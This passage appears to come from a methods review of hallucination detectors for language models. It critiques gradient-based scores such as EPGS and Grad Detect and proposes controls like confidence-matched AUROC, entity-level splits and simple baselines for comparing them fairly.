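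The score of 0.69 on Llama's associated errors is the most direct evidence about confident errors, but a probe could reach it without detecting truth. The probe on the subject's last token scored 0.65, although in a statement that begins with the person's name, that hidden state is computed before the model processes the rest of the statement. Most of the signal may therefore reflect how familiar the subject is, or which types of statement Llama tends to get wrong. The way the errors were selected could also raise the score. Every associated error depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, and many correct answers were below that average, so a probe could score above 0.5 by detecting that dependence alone.

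Activations probably contain some information about confident errors that output probabilities lack, but the signal is weak, and no one has yet shown that it concerns truth. In a comparison, the composition of the training set matters more than the type of classifier. When Cheang and colleagues mixed both kinds of error in training, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to 0.8, so a single probe may detect one kind better only by detecting the other worse. A comparison would therefore benefit from a second probe, trained only on confident answers, with the right and wrong ones selected by the same rule, and reported beside the ordinary one.

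## Running the gradient detectors

To run a gradient detector, researchers choose what to differentiate, which text to use as the target, and which model weights to take derivatives with respect to. They usually differentiate the cross-entropy loss, though some use the probability itself. These choices determine whether the score contains any information beyond the probability of the answer.

Choosing a target is difficult because the true answer isn't available. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, faced the same problem with image classifiers. They used an artificial label that marks every class as correct at once, and measured the squared length of the gradient in each group of weights. They expected a familiar image to need a small change to the weights and an unfamiliar one to need a larger change. A small classifier trained on these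 squared lengths distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.998 on pictures of house numbers for a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. But confident errors often concern familiar subjects, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs can miss them. Detectors for language models mostly use the model's own answer as the target, though one uses a fixed reply.

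### How much of the gradient is confidence

For a one-token answer y, the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Written in terms of the logits, this is

L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to logit i is pᵢ, the softmax probability. The first term adds −1 for the answer's own logit. The gradient at the logits is therefore the vector of probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the answer and 0 everywhere else (the one-hot answer). If p is the answer's probability, the gradient's length is

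√((1 − p)² + Σ pᵢ²)

where the sum covers all the other tokens. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p. If they are spread thinly over thousands of tokens, their squares add almost nothing and the length is close to 1 − p. If a single rival has all of the remaining probability, the length is √2 · (1 − p), or about 1.41(1 − p). In the teletext example, the gradient is −0.133 for "Oracle", 0.117 for "Ceefax" and 0.016 for "Prestel". Its length is 0.178, or 1.34 times 1 − p.

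| Probability of the answer | Length of the loss gradient at the logits |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 to 0.014 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 to 0.0014 |

A gradient detector can still rank answers largely by their confidence after a filter has kept only the confident ones. Answers with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 would both nearly always pass a test that requires five matching samples, but their gradients at the logits differ in length by a factor of about ten.

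Rounding can also erase the gradient. Many researchers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. A probability of 0.999 rounds to 1 in this format, so the derivative for the answer's logit becomes zero. Computing the softmax and the loss in 32-bit numbers is safer.

Detectors use gradients with respect to weights, which the chain rule gives. If J is the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every chosen weight, the gradient for the weights is Jᵀ times the gradient at the logits. Its length is a product of two factors:

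length for the weights = (length at the logits) × (sensitivity of the logits to the weights)

A gradient could add information through the second factor. When an answer has one plausible alternative, this factor measures how strongly small changes in the weights would alter the gap between the two logits. If confident errors depend on a narrow set of weights, as Liew and colleagues hypothesise, this sensitivity might be higher for errors than for facts. But it may also vary with things unrelated to truth, such as the wording of the question or the size of the hidden states.

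The choice of weights determines how much the second factor can vary. For the output matrix, which turns the last hidden state into logits, the second factor is the length of that hidden state. The model rescales the hidden state before this step, so its length probably varies little, and the gradient mostly reflects the model's confidence. Gradients for weights earlier in the model could add more information beyond confidence.

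In an answer with several tokens, the least certain token usually contributes most to the gradient. With the probabilities used earlier for "Henry VIII", 0.97 and 0.55, the two tokens' gradients at the logits have lengths of at least 0.03 and 0.45. The gradient is therefore less likely than perplexity to hide one doubtful token. However, much standard software averages the loss over the target tokens, so adding a highly predictable token to a one-token answer roughly halves the gradient. A comparison should state whether the detector adds or averages the token losses.

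### The gradient norm as uncertainty about the weights

The simplest gradient detector uses the length of the gradient, also called its norm, as the score. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, give this score a statistical meaning. Many slightly different sets of weights would fit the training data about as well as the ones training produced. If the answer's probability varies greatly across those sets, the data have not settled the matter. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. The derivation has three steps:

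1. Approximate the answer's probability near the trained weights θ* by a straight line, using a first-order Taylor expansion, where g is the gradient of the probability: p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*).
2. Take the variance of this expression over the plausible weights. If Σ is their covariance matrix, the variance is gᵀΣg.
3. Assume that every weight is equally uncertain and that the weights vary independently. The variance is then proportional to gᵀg, the squared length of the gradient.

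The third step is a strong assumption. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients for two answers are (0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.6). The squared lengths are 0.25 and 0.37, so the second answer looks more uncertain. If the weights' true variances were 4 and 0.01, the correct values would be 0.36 and 0.04, and the first answer would be more uncertain.

Grünefeld and colleagues argue that the alternatives to this assumption may be worse. Estimating the real covariance requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have, and substitute data can distort the estimate. They tested this with a small text classifier whose training data they had. The equal-variance score ranked test examples much as the full estimate did, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Estimates based on a single topic had lower correlations, from 0.920 to 0.962.

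They also compared the score with nearly exact calculations on toy classification problems, where the rank correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Agreement was worst for medium-sized networks and improved again for larger ones. Their largest test of this kind used networks of about 100 million parameters, but the language models they studied have billions, so applying the assumption to those models is an extrapolation.

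The method uses the gradient of the probability p instead of the gradient of the log-loss. Apart from its sign, the probability gradient is p times the log-loss gradient, so its length at the logits is between p(1 − p) and 1.41p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and falls on both sides. It is 0.09 for both a wild guess with p = 0.1 and an answer with p = 0.9, so the gradient's length can't reliably separate them. The log-loss gradient does separate them, because its length at the logits is at least 0.9 for the guess and at most 0.14 for the answer.

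Grünefeld and colleagues use p(1 − p) as a separate score for aleatoric uncertainty, which here means ambiguity in the question. This score requires no gradient and nearly equals the first factor of the epistemic score. A comparison should therefore check that p(1 − p) alone doesn't explain any advantage it finds for the epistemic score.

For longer answers, the method takes the gradient of the average token probability. The squared length of this gradient includes products between different tokens' gradients, so similar gradients reinforce each other and opposing ones partly cancel. The score has no natural scale, and the unknown variance of the weights differs between models. A classifier trained on the scores from three models did no better than chance on a fourth. Each model therefore needs its own cut-off.

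This score seems unlikely to catch confident errors. If the training text often links early teletext with Oracle, most sets of weights that fit the data would favour "Oracle", so the uncertainty would be low. On TriviaQA the epistemic score was close to chance. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that factual errors can occur even when plausible sets of weights agree.

### Removing the question or replacing the answer

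An earlier method, *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong* (2024), compares how the model processes an answer with and without the question. It uses a Taylor expansion to express the difference between the two outputs in terms of an embedding difference and a gradient, then trains a small classifier on both. It treats an answer that ignores the question as suspect. This makes sense for text that drifts from its prompt, but "Oracle" depends on the question about teletext as much as "Ceefax" would. Any success on confident errors would have to come from patterns the classifier learned from labelled examples.

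Grad Detect, which Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, describe, doesn't use the model's answer as a target at all. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a set of questions greedily, and an LLM judge labels each answer correct, incorrect or "did not answer".
2. For each question, the researcher appends a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and computes the loss on that reply.
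3. A backward pass gives the gradient in each layer for one group of weights, the down-projection. This is the last matrix in a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.
4. The researcher averages the gradients within each of the three categories to get a typical direction for each layer, called a reference gradient.
5. For a new question, the detector computes the cosine similarity between its gradient and the reference gradients, layer by layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.
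6. A small transformer trained on these similarities predicts the category.

The detector uses the model's own answer only for the labels. It scores a new question without the answer, so the score would be the same whether the model answered "Oracle" or "Ceefax". It predicts whether the model will get the question wrong, which is possible because greedy decoding gives one answer per question. It can't be used to choose between two answers or identify which of several samples is false.

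Grad Detect ignores the answer, so its score doesn't include the answer's probability, and cosine similarity discards the gradient's length. This helps with confident errors because the score doesn't automatically shrink as confidence grows. But the detector could succeed by learning which topics or types of question the model often gets wrong. Grad Detect therefore needs to be compared with a question-only baseline and with a probe on the question's last token, which has access to much the same information.

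The composition of the reference set also matters, as it does for probes. The "incorrect" reference is an average over all the model's errors, so if most of those are uncertain guesses, it mainly represents them. An obvious variation would be to add references for confident errors and confident correct answers.

Kamat and colleagues say they divided the questions equally into a reference set and a training set, but they do not describe a separate test set. Anyone who runs the method needs a third set for testing, because the small transformer could otherwise score well on questions it was trained on. Removing refusals before scoring is especially important because the method detects them almost perfectly.

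### Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity

The detector that Liew and colleagues propose for stubborn hallucinations is called Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity, or EPGS. It uses the model's own answer as the target and tests how the gradient changes when noise disturbs the question:

1. Generate the main answer and find the named entity in it with a separate tagging model. In "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan", the entity is "Christopher Nolan". Mask the other words so that only the entity's tokens count towards the loss.
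2. Compute the gradient of this loss for all the weights in the last transformer block, the model's final layer. This is the clean gradient, g.
3. Add random Gaussian noise to every number in the question's embeddings. The default standard deviation is 0.1.
4. Compute the gradient again with the noisy question and the same target, to get g′.
5. Multiply the length of the clean gradient by one minus the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

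S = ‖g‖ · (1 − cos(g, g′))

Suppose the clean gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. If noise changes it to (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the score is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. If noise changes it to (−4, 3), the two gradients are at right angles, so the cosine is 0 and the score is 5 × 1 = 5.

The mask is there because words such as "was directed by" are highly predictable, so they contribute little gradient and dilute the signal from the name. The mask matters less for one-word answers, but many of those are not named entities, such as "Troposphere" and "73", both correct answers in Liew and colleagues' paper. The paper doesn't give a rule for answers in which the tagger finds no entity. The simplest rule is to use the whole answer, and a comparison should report how often the tagger finds no entity.

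The published algorithm draws the noise once per question, so the same answer can get a different score on the next run. Averaging the score over several draws would make it steadier.

### Are confident errors sharper than facts?

EPGS is meant to measure sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum. In a model with a single weight w and loss ½aw², the gradient is zero at the minimum, w = 0, whatever the value of a. If w moves to 0.1, the gradient is 0.1a, which is 0.1 in a flat minimum with a = 1 and 1.0 in a sharp one with a = 10. With many weights, a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian replaces a, and its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the steepest direction.

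Liew and colleagues express their idea of broad and narrow support as the curvature hypothesis that facts lie in flat minima and confident errors lie in sharp ones.

They checked this directly on their 50 correct and 50 wrong TriviaQA answers by Llama-3-8B, all with a probability above 80%. To find λ_max, they used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian until it points in the direction of greatest curvature. On average, λ_max was 2.5 times larger for the wrong answers than for the correct ones. Its correlation with the EPGS score was 0.855.

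Curvature also depends on confidence. For a one-token answer, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits form a matrix with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. When the answer's probability p is above 0.5, the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is between p(1 − p) and 2p(1 − p). The Hessian with respect to the weights has one part that contains this matrix and another that contains the gradient at the logits, and both parts shrink towards zero as p approaches 1. Confident answers therefore tend to have low curvature whether they are true or false.

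With a cut-off of 80%, this effect could still be large. If the correct answers typically had a probability of 0.96 and the wrong ones 0.89, p(1 − p) would be 0.038 and 0.098, so confidence alone could account for a 2.5-fold difference in sharpness. Errors are usually somewhat less confident than correct answers, so a gap of this size is plausible, but Liew and colleagues do not report the average probability of each group. Confidence could also help explain the correlation of 0.855, since the EPGS score and λ_max would both rise as confidence fell. The check shows that EPGS tracks curvature fairly well on these answers, but not that curvature separates errors from equally confident correct answers.

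Research on memorisation gives the hypothesis partial support. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) review earlier findings that individual memorised examples tend to be sharp. Their own work averages curvature over many texts, and there the pattern reverses. Each memorised example is sharp in its own direction, which adds little to the average if it matters for only a few texts, while directions that many texts share keep a high average curvature. The researchers suppressed memorised material by removing the parts of the weights with low average curvature, which left much else intact.

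Their experiment with an image classifier comes closest to what Liew and colleagues have in mind. They trained the classifier with random labels on 10% of the images, which it could learn only by memorising them. Before the edit, it gave the memorised label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the memorised label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. In this experiment, the errors did depend on narrowly used weights, while shared weights supported the right answers.

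But random labels are an extreme case. An error like "Oracle" probably comes from a common association, so it may have broad support in the weights. Cheang and colleagues' results on associated errors also suggest this.

True facts can also be fragile. When Merullo and colleagues made a similar edit to OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, it kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions with a supporting text, but only 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% on naming companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities. The edit does not measure sharpness for single answers, and the researchers did not study false answers. Still, the results suggest that recalling a fact is closer to memorisation than the curvature hypothesis assumes,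 and that fragility depends on both how common a fact is and whether it is true.

Liew and colleagues consider it desirable for EPGS to flag such rare facts where mistakes have serious consequences. But the false alarms could be a problem in practice, because people often ask chatbots about things that are not widely known.

High curvature isn't a clear sign of memorisation either. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked curvature during the training of image diffusion models and found that curvature on the training images was already rising before the models began to reproduce those images. These are different models, and the curvature is with respect to the input, but the result is a reason to be careful about equating sharpness with memorisation.

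Dinh and co-authors raised a more basic objection in 2017, arguing that sharpness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the curvature but not the outputs, so the same function can be made to look flat or sharp.

Liew and colleagues reply that they never rescale the model, because they compare answers within one fixed set of weights. They also cite evidence that sharpness predicts how well trained networks generalise. They add that EPGS measures sensitivity to the input, which has a clear meaning however the weights are scaled.

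The reply only partly works. Suppose the gradient for one answer has length 3 in the first layer and 1 in the second, and the gradient for another answer has lengths 1 and 2. The total lengths are 3.2 and 2.2. Multiplying the first layer's weights by ten and dividing the second's by ten scales the gradients the opposite way, so the lengths become 0.3 and 10 for the first answer and 0.1 and 20 for the second. The totals are now 10 and 20, so the ranking has reversed even though the model's outputs are the same. The defence based on input sensitivity doesn't help, because the EPGS score uses gradients with respect to weights.

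Sharpness may be informative in the particular scaling of the weights that training produces, but only experiments can show whether it is. Researchers could test how much the scaling matters in a Llama model by multiplying the last block's up-projection matrix by ten and dividing its down-projection matrix by ten. The model's outputs would stay the same apart from rounding, so any change in the detector's AUROC would come from the scaling.

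### Can noise on the question replace changes to the weights?

Sharpness concerns changes to the weights, but EPGS changes the question's embeddings. Liew and colleagues connect the two with a lemma about a single linear step in the last block, which multiplies a hidden state h by a weight matrix W. If noise changes h by Δh, this change to the weights has the same effect on the output:

ΔW = W · Δh · hᵀ / ‖h‖²

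For example, let W be (2, 1) and h be (1, 1), so the output is 3. If noise changes h to (1.1, 1), the output rises to 3.2. Leaving h alone and changing W to (2.1, 1.1) also gives 3.2.

The outputs match, but the gradients differ slightly. The gradient of the output with respect to W is the hidden state, which is (1.1, 1) in the noisy case and (1, 1) in the other. EPGS compares gradients, so the equivalence it relies on is only approximate even in this simple example. The real block also applies the same weights to many tokens, and a change to W that reproduces the noise for one token will generally not reproduce it for the others.

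A theorem then links the noisy gradient to curvature by showing that the gradient's length is at most about λ_max times the size of the equivalent weight change. A flat minimum therefore produces a small gradient, but a sharp minimum doesn't necessarily produce a large one, since the noise may push the weights in a direction that isn't steep.

All of this holds only for small disturbances, and the default noise is large. Liew and colleagues report that its total length on TriviaQA is 8 times that of the original embeddings for Llama-2-7B, 14 times for Llama-3-8B and 47 times for Mistral-7B. For Llama-3-8B, the cosine similarity between the original and the noisy embeddings would be about 0.07, because the noise is 14 times as long as the original and nearly at right angles to it. The model then receives nearly random input.

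Liew and colleagues found that the AUROC on TriviaQA changed little as they varied the noise a thousandfold. They conclude that sharpness is a large-scale feature of the loss, with basins distinct enough to detect even with very large perturbations. A simpler explanation is that the score depends mostly on the clean gradient, which the noise doesn't affect.

A researcher who wants a local test should use much less noise. Even at a standard deviation of 0.001, the smallest that Liew and colleagues tried, the length of the noise is 8%, 14% and 47% of the embedding length in the three models. Setting the noise to a fixed fraction of the embedding length, such as 1%, would be better because different models would then receive comparable disturbances.

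### Why the score depends on the clean gradient

The theorem also assumes that the gradient at the model's answer is zero before noise is added. If that were exactly true, ‖g‖ and every EPGS score would be zero.

The gradient of a single answer need not be zero. Training reduces the average loss over a huge amount of text, so the gradients of individual texts can be large as long as they roughly cancel. An answer's gradient does approach zero as its probability approaches 1, whether the answer is correct or not.

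The printed examples show that the clean gradient can be large. A score is never more than twice the length of the clean gradient, because one minus a cosine can't exceed 2. "Oracle" scored 87, so its clean gradient had a length of at least 43. A theory that starts from a gradient of zero doesn't describe this case well.

The clean gradient matters even more because of how the score combines its two factors. Suppose the clean gradient has length 0.1 and noise adds a change of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine is 0.10, so the score is 0.090. If the minimum were ten times sharper and the change had length 10, the cosine would be 0.01 and the score 0.099, only 10% higher. Doubling both the clean gradient and the change would double the score. Once noise has turned the gradient through about a right angle, the score nearly equals the length of the clean gradient. The default noise is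 so strong that this may happen for most questions.

The cosine also ignores the length of the noisy gradient, so multiplying g′ by 100 leaves the score unchanged. Yet Liew and colleagues motivate EPGS with a spike in gradient size when noise disturbs a sharp minimum. They argue that a large random change will usually turn the gradient as well as lengthen it. That is reasonable, but how far the gradient turns depends on the size of the change relative to the clean gradient. When the model is confident and the clean gradient is short, even a modest change can turn it completely.

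EPGS may therefore be close to a plain gradient norm, which partly reflects confidence. One result suggests that it still adds information beyond confidence. Gradients from the last block worked better than gradients from the output matrix, where confidence should account for nearly all of the variation in the norm. If EPGS measured only confidence, the two should have worked about equally well. But that test did not hold confidence constant, and Liew and colleagues do not report how well the clean norm works by itself.

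Running EPGS already produces the numbers needed to test whether its score improves on simpler measures. For every question, researchers should save the final score, the answer's probability p, the lengths of both gradients and their cosine. They can then compare the score with ‖g‖ alone and with 1 − p. If the score does no better than ‖g‖, the noise adds nothing, and if ‖g‖ does no better than 1 − p, the answer's probability would have been enough.

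## Giving every detector the same conditions

A detector can score best in a comparison because of favourable labels, more training data, a lucky setting or a weak baseline. The controls in this table remove those advantages and are listed in the order a researcher would apply them.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use one model, one prompt, one set of answers and one set of labels | A detector is better, when the labels merely suited it |
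| Keep the test's entities and datasets out of training | A probe detects falsehood, when it remembers topics |
| Give trained detectors the same labelled data | Gradients beat hidden states, when the probe had less to learn from |
| Choose settings on separate questions | A setting works, when it was the luckiest of a dozen |
| Count all the computing | A detector is cheap, when the timing left out part of its work |
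| Add four simple baselines | A score is new, when it tracks length or topic |
| Match answers on confidence | A detector catches confident errors, when it measures confidence |

### One set of answers and labels

Researchers should generate the main answers once, save them and run every detector on the saved text. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues save each main answer with five sampled answers, the token probabilities and the hidden states, and all their detectors work from those files. A gradient detector couldn't, because the files contain no gradients. Researchers would have to run the model again on the saved question and answer, with the same prompt, weights and number format. Grünefeld and colleagues, for example, used compressed versions of their models, most at 4 bits per weight. Taking gradients from a 16-bit copy and entropies from a 4-bit copy would test the detectors on two slightly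 different models.

All detectors need to be scored against the same labels, and repeating the comparison with a second set is useful because the choice of labeller can change which detector scores highest. On Llama-2-7B's answers to SQuAD, Liew and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.69 for EPGS, their noise-based gradient detector, and 0.68 for effective rank when BERTScore supplies the labels. With F1 labels, EPGS scores 0.71 and effective rank 0.76.

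Preparing the text differently for one detector can also decide the result. EPGS masks everything in the answer except the named entity. Without the mask, its AUROC on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.69 to 0.63 on SQuAD and from 0.70 to 0.61 on Natural Questions, below most of the rival detectors on both sets. On Llama-3-8B it still led without the mask, so the mask doesn't fully explain its lead. But any detector that uses token probabilities could use the same mask, and a fair comparison would include it for all of them.

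### Splitting by entity, dataset and model

Li and colleagues divide each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same share of errors in each part. A random split can still put closely related questions in both the training and test sets. If the training set has a question about which teletext service ITV ran and the test set has one about which service came first, a probe may do well only because it has learned that this model gets teletext questions wrong.

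The remedy is to group questions that share an entity, in either the question or the reference answer, and to keep each group in one part of the data. This is easiest with PopQA, whose questions come from the Wikidata database, so each has an identified subject. For TriviaQA, a named-entity tagger can identify most of the entities. A second test on a dataset not used in training then shows whether the detector depends on one dataset's style of question.

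Transfer to another model is harder to test. A probe fitted to one model can't be used on another, because the dimensions of the new model's hidden states represent different things. Researchers can only train a new probe on that model and see whether the method works again.

A detector that produces a single number can be tested more strictly by fitting a classifier to some models and applying it to another. When Grünefeld and colleagues tested the gradient norm this way, its average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. For Microsoft's Phi-4 it was 0.37 and 0.40, so the relationship learned from the other models was reversed. Dividing the norm by the overall size of the weights didn't help. Anyone who uses this score on a new model therefore has to check whether higher values indicate errors or correct answers.

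### Equal labelled data

Perplexity, semantic entropy and EPGS need no labelled answers, while correctness probes and Grad Detect, the gradient detector that uses fixed replies such as "Sure", are trained on them. Comparing EPGS with a probe helps someone decide whether labelling is worth the trouble, but it doesn't show whether gradients contain more information than hidden states. For that, a trained gradient detector should be compared with a trained probe, and a label-free score with other label-free scores.

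Kamat and colleagues tested Grad Detect against a trained probe. For Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA, Grad Detect had an AUROC of 0.84 and the probe had 0.74. But Grad Detect used every layer and the probe used only the last, which is rarely the best one. The probe also scored below the model's highest softmax probability (0.76), so it was probably a weak baseline.

A closer match would be to train the same small transformer on hidden states from every layer, taken at the end of the question. The probe should also get the labelled questions that Grad Detect uses for its reference gradients. Any remaining gap would then come from the difference between gradients and activations.

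Scores that don't require labels can still use them. Grünefeld and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to every score, including the baselines, so that the data determined whether a high or low value indicated a hallucination. A researcher could also train one classifier on answer probability, semantic entropy and length together. If that classifier did as well as a probe trained on the same labels, the probe's advantage over each single score would not be evidence that hidden states contain information beyond those three measures.

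### Choosing settings on separate questions

Every detector has settings, such as the layer, the number of samples or the size of the noise. Choosing them on the test questions inflates the result. If a researcher tries twelve versions of a detector that is no better than chance, and each AUROC has an independent random error of 0.03, the best of the twelve will average about 0.55.

The effect of the settings can be larger. The table shows what Liew and colleagues found when they varied the noise in EPGS on Llama-2-7B.

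| Standard deviation of the noise | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.757 |
| 0.01 | 0.764 | 0.738 | 0.746 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.763 | 0.692 | 0.695 |
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.779 |

The EPGS paper describes the variation in AUROC across noise levels as less than 2%, which is true only of TriviaQA. On SQuAD, the choice of noise level changes the AUROC by 0.11, while EPGS at its default leads the next-best detector by only 0.01. The default gave the worst score on two of the three datasets, so the researchers clearly didn't pick it to make the method look better. Someone who picked the noise level with the best test score would report a much larger lead. The scores also fall and then rise again as the noise grows, which may be partly due to chance because the noise was drawn only once.

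The choice of layer matters as much. On Mistral-7B's SQuAD answers, EPGS had an AUROC of 0.77 with gradients from the last block and 0.68 with gradients from a middle one. For Grad Detect, Kamat and colleagues tried twelve combinations of reference category and fixed reply and reported the best. The twelve differed by less than two percentage points in accuracy, so choosing the best probably inflated the result only slightly.

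The direction of the score is also a setting. A researcher should fix it on validation data and keep it even if the test AUROC falls below 0.5.

### Counting the computing

Times in seconds depend on the hardware and software, so it is better to also count forward passes, which compute the probabilities for a given text, and backward passes. Sampling an answer takes the most computation because the model needs a separate step for each new token. The table shows the computation each detector adds after the model has generated the main answer.

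| Detector | Sampled answers | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, or a probe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy or EigenScore, with ten samples | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| P(True), with five samples | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient norm | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad Detect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EPGS | 0 | 2 | 2, for the last block only |

Grünefeld and colleagues count only the backward pass for the gradient norm. But a backward pass needs intermediate values that ordinary text generation discards, so most users would have to run the forward pass again.

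They report that the gradient norm is 46 to 107 times faster than the sampling baselines. For Llama-3.2-3B, it took 0.08 seconds per question, compared with 8.94 for semantic entropy. These times exclude generating the main answer, which every method needs. Generating ten samples took about 8.2 seconds, so one answer takes roughly 0.8. Including it brings the totals to about 0.9 and 9.8 seconds, which makes the gradient norm about 11 times faster, still a large advantage and closer to what a user would notice.

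Liew and colleagues report 263 seconds for EPGS on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, 123 for length-normalised entropy and 2,847 for EigenScore. The EigenScore comparison is hard to trust because they also report 123 seconds for semantic entropy, which needs several sampled answers just as EigenScore does. Finding the eigenvalues of a ten-by-ten matrix takes almost no time, so the times for semantic entropy and EigenScore probably include different amounts of sampling. EPGS raised peak memory only from about 14.0 to 15.6 gigabytes, so it still fits on a good consumer graphics card.

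Grad Detect takes 92 milliseconds per question on Qwen2.5-3B with all layers and 68 with the last five, about 2 and 1.5 times as long as a plain forward pass, which takes 45. Preparing the detector takes far longer, at 7 to 14 seconds per question, based on Kamat and colleagues' estimate of two to four hours to process 1,000 questions on a model of this size. Li and colleagues report such times in a good format, giving the total for 100 answers and dividing it into preparing the inputs, training and scoring.

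Equal computing here means checking what else could be done in the time each detector takes. For example, the time EPGS takes for its two backward passes could be used to query a second model. The detectors don't all have to use the same amount of computing, since extra samples would hardly help semantic entropy on confident errors.

### Four baselines to beat

Every comparison needs the probability of the answer, the length of the answer, a question-only predictor and, for EPGS, the norm of the gradient before any noise is added. All but the question-only predictor take almost no extra work to compute. Answer length matters because wrong answers tend to be longer, and the noise-free gradient norm matters because it may account for most of the EPGS score.

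The question-only predictor never sees the answer, so it can only learn which questions the model tends to get wrong. That can be enough for a good score. Suppose a model is confident about 500 questions on television and gets 200 of them wrong, and is equally confident about 500 on geography and gets 50 wrong. A detector that flags every television question puts 80% of the errors, but only 40% of the correct answers, in its high-scoring group. Its AUROC is

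0.80 × 0.60 + ½ × (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.70

Published results suggest that much of a trained detector's skill comes from the question. Skill here means AUROC above the chance level of 0.5. In the 2024 experiments by Orgad and colleagues, probes at the end of the question had about three quarters (Mistral) and four fifths (Llama) of the skill of probes at the answer. In the 2025 tests by Cheang and colleagues on associated errors, probes at the subject's last token had about half (Mistral) and four fifths (Llama) of the skill of probes at the last token overall.

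Grad Detect is the most striking case. It ignores the model's answer, so it is a question-only predictor with access to the model's weights, though Kamat and colleagues don't present it that way. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86 on eleven models, higher than that of every method in the comparison that used the answer. Semantic entropy scored 0.74 to 0.81. The exact figures are uncertain because there was no clearly separate test set, but a gap of about 0.06 on nearly every model is hard to dismiss.

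All these predictors use the model's internal state, which may encode how familiar the subject is to the model. A stricter baseline trains a small separate classifier on the text of the question alone. Its only information about the model is which training questions the model got wrong, so its score comes entirely from topic and wording. Running both versions would show how much of a probe's success depends on the model's internals.

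A detector can still be useful when the question-only score is strong. Someone who wants to send risky questions to a search engine may not care why they are risky. But a strong question-only score rules out the claim that the detector recognises false answers. To support that claim, a researcher can sample several answers to each question and compare the right and wrong ones within the same question. A question-only predictor gives every answer to a question the same score, so its AUROC in this comparison is exactly 0.5. This method works worst for confident errors, because the model rarely produces the right answer as well, and a right answer typed in by hand would stand out by its low probability.

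### The matched-confidence test

Confidence is the hardest influence to remove because it affects nearly every score, including gradient scores within a confident subset. The matched-confidence test compares each error only with correct answers of about the same probability:

1. Compute the probability of every main answer.
2. Sort the answers into bins by that probability.
3. Compute the detector's AUROC separately in each bin.
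4. Average the results, weighting each bin by its number of pairs of one error and one correct answer.

The table gives an invented example with 200 errors and 1,000 correct answers.

| Probability of the answer | Errors | Correct answers | Pairs | AUROC of the gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 100 | 150 | 15,000 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 to 0.97 | 60 | 250 | 15,000 | 0.55 |
| 0.97 to 1.00 | 40 | 600 | 24,000 | 0.54 |
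| Average within bins | | | 54,000 | 0.55 |
| All answers together | 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.75 |

Most of the 200,000 pairs combine answers from different bins. For simplicity, the gradient score in this example is always higher in a less confident bin. The detector therefore wins all 121,000 pairs in which the error comes from a less confident bin than the correct answer, and loses the 25,000 in which it comes from a more confident one. Adding the pairs within bins gives

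(121,000 + 0.55 × 54,000) / 200,000 = 0.75

A score based only on the probability bin would correctly rank the same 121,000 pairs and tie on the 54,000, for an AUROC of 0.74. The gradient adds 0.01 to the AUROC from probability alone.

If the bins are wide, differences in confidence within each bin can still affect the comparison. For example, probabilities of 0.971 and 0.999 both fall in the top bin, but their gradients at the logits differ in length by a factor of about 30. The researcher should therefore compute the AUROC of the probability inside each bin. If it is well above 0.5, the bins are too wide. Alternatively, the researcher can pair each error with the correct answer closest to it in probability and count how often the detector gives the error the higher score.

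Logistic regression avoids bins altogether. With p for the answer's probability and s for the detector's score, the model is

log odds of error = a + b · log((1 − p)/p) + c · s

The researcher fits the regression on training questions with and without the gradient score and compares the two AUROCs on test questions. The regression uses a logarithm because probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equal, so a regression on p itself would barely separate them. Adding the gradient score could then raise the AUROC just by recovering a difference that p already contained.

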